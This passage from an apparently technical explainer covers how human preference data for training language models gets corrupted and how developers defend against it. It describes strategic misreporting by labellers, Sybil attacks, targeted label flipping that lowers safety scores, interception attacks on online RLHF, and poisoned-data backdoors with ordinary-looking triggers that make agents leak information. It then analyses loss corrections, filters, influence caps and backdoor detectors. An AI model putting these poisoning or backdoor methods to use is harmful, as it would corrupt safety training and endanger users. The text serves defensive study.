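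The simulated cheaters were also simple. Each copied everything, guessed everything or followed a fixed habit. A worker who reads the responses and then blends their own view with a chatbot's would be harder to catch. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because their questions were difficult or they were cheating too. A result of 0.85 means an honest worker ranks below a cheater 15% of the time.

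Researchers have since applied the same idea to AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards a model for answers that make other models' answers easier to predict, and uses the reward to evaluate or train the model.

### Workers who care what the model learns

Peer prediction relies on workers wanting money, but someone who wants to change the model may be willing to give up a bonus. Such a worker need not be malicious. A worker with strong opinions may exaggerate them to move the model toward their views, just as voters sometimes misstate their preferences to help a favourite candidate.

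Kleine Buening and colleagues studied whether a training method can remove workers' reason to misreport. They call a method strategyproof if no worker can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In their setting, each worker's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the developer wants to maximize average satisfaction.

One of their examples has two workers and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. The first worker cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores ½ on both features, while Response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth.

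| | First worker's satisfaction | Second worker's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Response B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both workers are honest, the method picks A. But if the first worker's labels falsely suggest a dislike of warmth as strong as their love of brevity, that dislike cancels the second worker's preference for warmth. The method then compares A and B on brevity alone, and B wins by ¾ to ½. The first worker gains ¼, and the second loses all the value they would have got from A.

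Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how one worker can do the almost unlimited harm mentioned earlier, by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including that worker. This false preference outweighs the others' real ones, so the method picks a response that is nearly worthless to everybody else and only slightly useful to the dishonest worker. The group can lose almost everything it stood to gain. This is a worst case for one existing training method, and it assumes that the dishonest worker knows what the others want.

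Any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible outcome, where k is the number of workers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Under this theorem, a voting rule that can choose among three or more options and gives nobody a reason to lie must always follow the same single voter.

Suppose ten workers each have a different favourite response, which is worth 1 to that worker and almost nothing to the others. All ten share the same second choice, which is worth nearly 1 to each of them. Picking the second choice gives a total value of nearly 10, while a rule that follows one worker picks that worker's favourite, for a total of about 1. With a hundred workers, the strategyproof rule could achieve as little as 1% of the best outcome.

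The proposed compromise, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small reason to lie in exchange for a much better result. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a worker's labels most probable.) It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each worker's weights separately from that worker's own labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, since the labels are noisy.
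3. For each feature, take the median weight across the workers, for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five workers put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on brevity, both the average and the median are 3. If the worker who chose 5 claims 500 instead, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. Raising a weight that is already above the median does not change the median.

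With n labels from each worker and d features, the most anyone can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halve it. The gain can be larger if a worker's comparisons cover only a narrow range of what the model might do. The shortfall from the best possible model is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median in place of an average, and it shrinks as more workers join. The second comes from noise in the estimates, and it grows with the number of workers unless each of them supplies more labels. Going from 10 workers to 100 makes the first term about three times smaller. To stop the second from growing, each worker would have to supply 100 times as many labels.

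The compromise avoids the k-times penalty only because it assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. This is rarely possible in real responses, since a shorter answer usually leaves out detail. The method also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and that satisfaction is a simple weighted sum of them, whereas a reward model learns its own features from text. It needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's weights, which rules out most chatbot users, who vote only occasionally.

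A median also offers little protection against a Sybil attack. One person with three of the five accounts in the brevity example could set the median to any value.

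## Training methods that tolerate corrupted data

A developer can also assume that some false records will get past the checks, and choose a training method that limits the damage. The best-understood method corrects the loss for random errors, but it does almost nothing against errors aimed at one subject. Methods that can resist a deliberate attacker need either far more labels or trustworthy information about who supplied them.

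### Correcting the loss for random errors

Suppose that something reverses each label with a known probability e, below one half, whatever the comparison. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary loss on the stored label and L(opposite) the loss on the reverse of it. The corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(opposite)] / (1 − 2e).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, used this loss for DPO and showed that it also works for reward models. To see why, let A be the loss on the true label and B the loss on the false one. With probability 1 − e the record is true, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)A − eB] / (1 − 2e). With probability e the record is false, and A and B change places. In the average of the two cases the B terms cancel, leaving

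[(1 − e)²A − e²A] / (1 − 2e) = A,

because (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased: on average it equals the loss on clean labels, even though the developer doesn't know which labels are false.

The disadvantage is that individual values vary more. The two possible values differ by (B − A)/(1 − 2e), so the variance is

e(1 − e)(B − A)² / (1 − 2e)².

Under the Bradley-Terry model, B − A is the difference between the two responses' scores. The table uses a difference of 2. Its last column gives Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate of how many times as many labels the method needs compared with training on clean data. This factor is 1/(1 − 2e)², the same as for ranking a close pair.

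| Share of labels reversed | Variance of the corrected loss | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 5.25 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 24 | 25 times |
| 45% | 99 | 100 times |

At 50% the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero.

The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to the strength of every record's push on the score difference, even when the label is false. This addition is 0.125 when e is 10%. In the earlier example with a score difference of 2, the push rises from 0.12 to 0.24 for an agreeing label and from 0.88 to 1.01 for a reversed one. The method works because true labels outnumber false ones. An older method, conservative DPO, adds e × L(opposite) where the corrected loss subtracts it, which makes training more cautious but leaves it biased.

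Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a small model that wrote film reviews, after reversing 40% of 10,000 preferences. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. With a reward model and PPO, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. These tests suited the method because the errors were random and the researchers knew how common they were.

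With real labels, the developer has to estimate the rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most human labelling, while *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put errors in common datasets at 20% to 40%. A wrong guess can do harm. If a share p' of the recorded labels favour response A, the corrected loss estimates the true share as

(p' − e) / (1 − 2e).

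If 90% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, the share of labels favoring A, p', is 0.82. Correcting for a 10% flip rate recovers the true share of 0.9. Correcting for a 20% flip rate gives 1.03, which is impossible for a share, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart without limit.

### Why the correction fails against a targeted attack

In the earlier example, an attacker reversed 150 of the 200 labels on one subject in a dataset of 100,000. The overall reversal rate is 0.15%, so the correction adds only 0.0015 to each record's push. On the attacked subject, 30% of the recorded labels favour the better response. The correction lowers this estimate to 29.94% and moves the margin from −0.847 to −0.850, slightly further in the wrong direction.

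Raising the assumed rate to 10% increases the error, lowering the estimate to 25% and the margin to −1.10. Using the subject's own rate of 75% would recover the true figure of 90% exactly, but a developer who knew that rate would already have found the attack.

### Estimating which labels are false

Some newer methods, including the loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), still apply one correction to the whole dataset. Others try to judge each record. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes one method that treats false labels as rare outliers and another that looks for them by comparing how predictable the two responses are. The paper itself proposes learning a separate weight for each record.

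Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each worker is during training. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the worker's current reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

Suppose the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 0.12. If the worker's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.55, and training still slightly favours the recorded choice. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.17, and training mostly favours the other choice. The worker's new reliability is the average w of their labels. This method resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that the model takes the place of the other workers, so it works on comparisons that only one person judged.

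Cao and colleagues compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 40.8% with plain DPO, 37.3% with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, and 44.1% with RE-PO. The training data did not identify individual workers, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if they came from one worker. On a dataset from 227 identified people, RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

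The proof that RE-PO finds each worker's true reliability assumes that the model's probabilities already match people's preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat false labels as correct. Like Dawid and Skene's method, RE-PO also gives each worker a single reliability estimate for all subjects, so if a worker lies a few times about one subject, it has to rely on the model's probabilities to detect those lies.

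*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) relies on the model even more. It checks whether training has moved the model toward or away from each label, then reinforces the label, reverses it, or treats the pair as a tie. When the researchers reversed 20% of labels at random, the method rated a reversed label as more suspicious than an unaltered one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

When Cho and colleagues reversed labels only on pairs they classed as hard, the figure fell to 29% with 5% reversed, so the false labels looked less suspicious than the rest. With 20% reversed, it was still only 49%. They caution that the unaltered labels also contain natural mistakes, so these figures don't measure accuracy exactly. Still, detection did worst in the 5% test, which resembles an attack on a few chosen labels more than the random test does.

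### Guarantees against a deliberate attacker

Other research assumes that an adversary may alter any records, in any way, up to a fixed share ε of the dataset, rather than that errors are random. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes methods that find a set of plausible reward models, then choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the set. This behaviour is provably close to the best possible, and the gap depends on ε and on how well the data cover the situations that matter.

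Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards depend on d features and a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to dε, even if the adversary alters only the rewards. With 10 features and ε at 0.15%, the product is 0.015. With 1,000 features it is 1.5, which makes the guarantee useless if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the constants are near one. The paper also proves that no method can adapt to an unknown ε when the data cover the possibilities poorly.

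Such caution can leave the developer without a usable result on rare subjects. Suppose the developer wants protection against any 150 reversed labels. Each reversal changes the lead of one response over the other by two votes, so only a lead of more than 300 is safe. If 90% of people prefer the better response, a subject needs more than 375 honest labels to produce that lead. The developer would have to treat the result on a subject with 200 labels as unproven, even if nobody had attacked it.

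*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that request new comparisons as they learn. The attacker intercepts the answers, leaving them unchanged when the system tries the behaviour the attacker wants and replacing them with answers that make any other behaviour look worthless. The system soon settles on the attacker's chosen behaviour, and the attacker then has few answers left to alter. In a simulated grid where moving right earned the most reward, the attack taught the system to move down.

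Yang and colleagues' defence requests the same comparison m times and assumes that the attacker alters at most C of the answers. It then raises the average result by C/(C + m) of its distance from 1, which encourages the system to keep trying options that the attacker may have made look bad. The proof requires that the developer knows C and that m is large enough. Yang and colleagues note that no defence is possible if C has no limit.

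In the test, the defended system chose the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as an ordinary system under no attack. But with the test's settings, the formula for m gives about 8 trillion answers per comparison, and the attacker could alter only about 5 million of them. That is less than one in a million, too few to noticeably change an ordinary average. The test therefore gives little evidence about an attacker who controls even 1% of the answers. On a chatbot, where each comparison usually gets one answer, the assumption would hold only if no answers were false.

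### Filtering records before training

A simpler approach is to delete suspicious records. *PORT* describes a version of DPO that drops any pair to which an existing reward model assigns too small a margin, and another that limits the influence of outlying pairs. The first version could discard many honest labels on close comparisons.

Filters that remove records with a high loss can also remove the wrong ones if the model learned from the poisoned data. On the attacked subject, such a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the worse response, which most of the recorded labels favor. A false label then has a loss of 0.36 and an honest label has a loss of 1.20, so the filter would delete the honest labels first. To avoid this, the developer needs a reward model trained on data that the attacker could not reach.

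An influence score measures a record's effect on the model instead of its loss. It estimates how much the loss on some trusted test comparison would change if the developer removed the record. If g_test and g_record are the gradients of the two losses, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and n is the number of records, the change is approximately

(1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_record.

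A negative value means that removing the record would improve the test result. Such values can expose false labels that look ordinary, but only if the developer has a trusted comparison on the attacked subject. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model.

The developer can instead limit each worker's total influence. Suppose one account supplied all 150 false labels, while other people supplied the remaining 50, of which 45 favour the better response. If each account's total weight on any subject is capped at 10, the attacker's labels count as one vote for the better response and nine against. The totals become 46 for the better response and 14 against, and the margin rises from −0.85 to 1.19.

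An attacker who divides the same labels among five accounts can still force a tie at 50 to 50, so how well the limit works depends on the checks on opening accounts. The limit also discards good data, because a doctor who carefully judged 100 comparisons about drug doses would count for no more than someone who judged ten.

### Filtering with the reward model's internal features

*SAFER* finds records that affect safety by examining the reward model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 16,384 features, the researchers kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rated as closely related to safety. One responds to insults, for example, and another to refusals to help with illegal acts. Each pair then gets a score for how much safer the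 preferred response looks than the rejected one.

The researchers used the score both to attack and to clean a dataset of about 102,000 pairs:

| Change to the training data | Safety score, 1-billion-parameter model | Safety score, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.84 | 93.92 |
| Reverse the 5% with the highest scores | 71.76 | 75.14 |
| Remove 4% at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
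| Remove the 4% with the lowest scores | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The attack barely affected the models' scores on ordinary chat, so a general test would not have revealed it. Removing more than 4% of the data didn't improve results further, and the researchers suggest that heavier filtering discards rare but useful examples. The improvement from cleaning is also modest, given that randomly reversing 0.5% of labels happened to raise the smaller model's score by almost a point.

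They cleaned only the original data and did not test whether the filter could find labels they had reversed. The filter seems likely to find some, because reversing a label reverses the sign of its score, so the pairs the attack chose would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This assumes the attack has not already distorted the features. The filter would miss false labels about anything the 32 features do not measure, such as a wrong date or a biased product recommendation.

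### Testing the trained model

If false records reach training, the developer can still look for a backdoor by adding possible triggers to ordinary tasks and watching for a change in behaviour. The search is enormous, because even three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow a trillion combinations. Looking for strange text doesn't narrow it much, since the most effective triggers may look normal. Boisvert and colleagues found that, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary-looking text caused a browser agent to leak information in 98.2% of tests, compared with 8.4% for an equally long string of random codes.

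The weight-based detector that Boisvert and colleagues tested does not need to guess the trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the trained model's and finds the main directions in which training changed them. It then flags any task that activates those directions more strongly or more weakly than a set of clean tasks did. Boisvert and colleagues attribute its near-constant false alarms to the choice of clean tasks. In the tool-using test, most of these were general tool requests, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. Clean tasks that more closely match the ones being checked might reduce the false alarms.

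Larger models did not resist the attack either. With 5% of the data poisoned, tool-using agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each leaked information in about 99.7% of tests, while the smallest, with 3 billion, did so in 47%.

For preference labels, the developer can train one reward model on all the data and another without the labels from a particular group of workers, then use both to score a large set of new responses. The subjects on which the two models disagree most are worth inspecting, and the developer can find them without knowing the right answers beforehand. If the group includes the account behind the 150 false labels, leaving the group out changes the margin on the subject of those labels from −0.85 to 2.20.

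If the attacker's accounts are spread evenly over ten random groups, leaving out any one group removes a tenth of the false labels and a tenth of the honest ones, so the margin stays at −0.85 every time. Grouping accounts by payment details, registration date or network address is more likely to put an attacker's accounts together. Two training runs on the same data differ slightly, so the developer should repeat each run before accusing anyone.

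### Keeping records of origin

To remove a worker's data later, the developer has to know where it went. Each label or demonstration needs a record of the account that supplied it, when it arrived, and which training runs used it. Material derived from this data needs the same kind of record. For example, a false label may have helped to create a test question, or an agent trained on a poisoned demonstration may have produced more demonstrations.

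Deleting false records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably fix the model either, since the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted survived it. The developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the false records, and train again without them. If the records are preference labels, the developer has to replace the reward model first, then repeat the reinforcement learning that used its scores.

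Dividing the workers among ten reward models and using the median of their scores would reduce the computation needed for part of this. Removing one worker would then require retraining only one model, and an attacker who could influence only that model could not set the median alone. But each model would train on only about 20 of the 200 labels on a rare subject, which may be too few to learn what people prefer.
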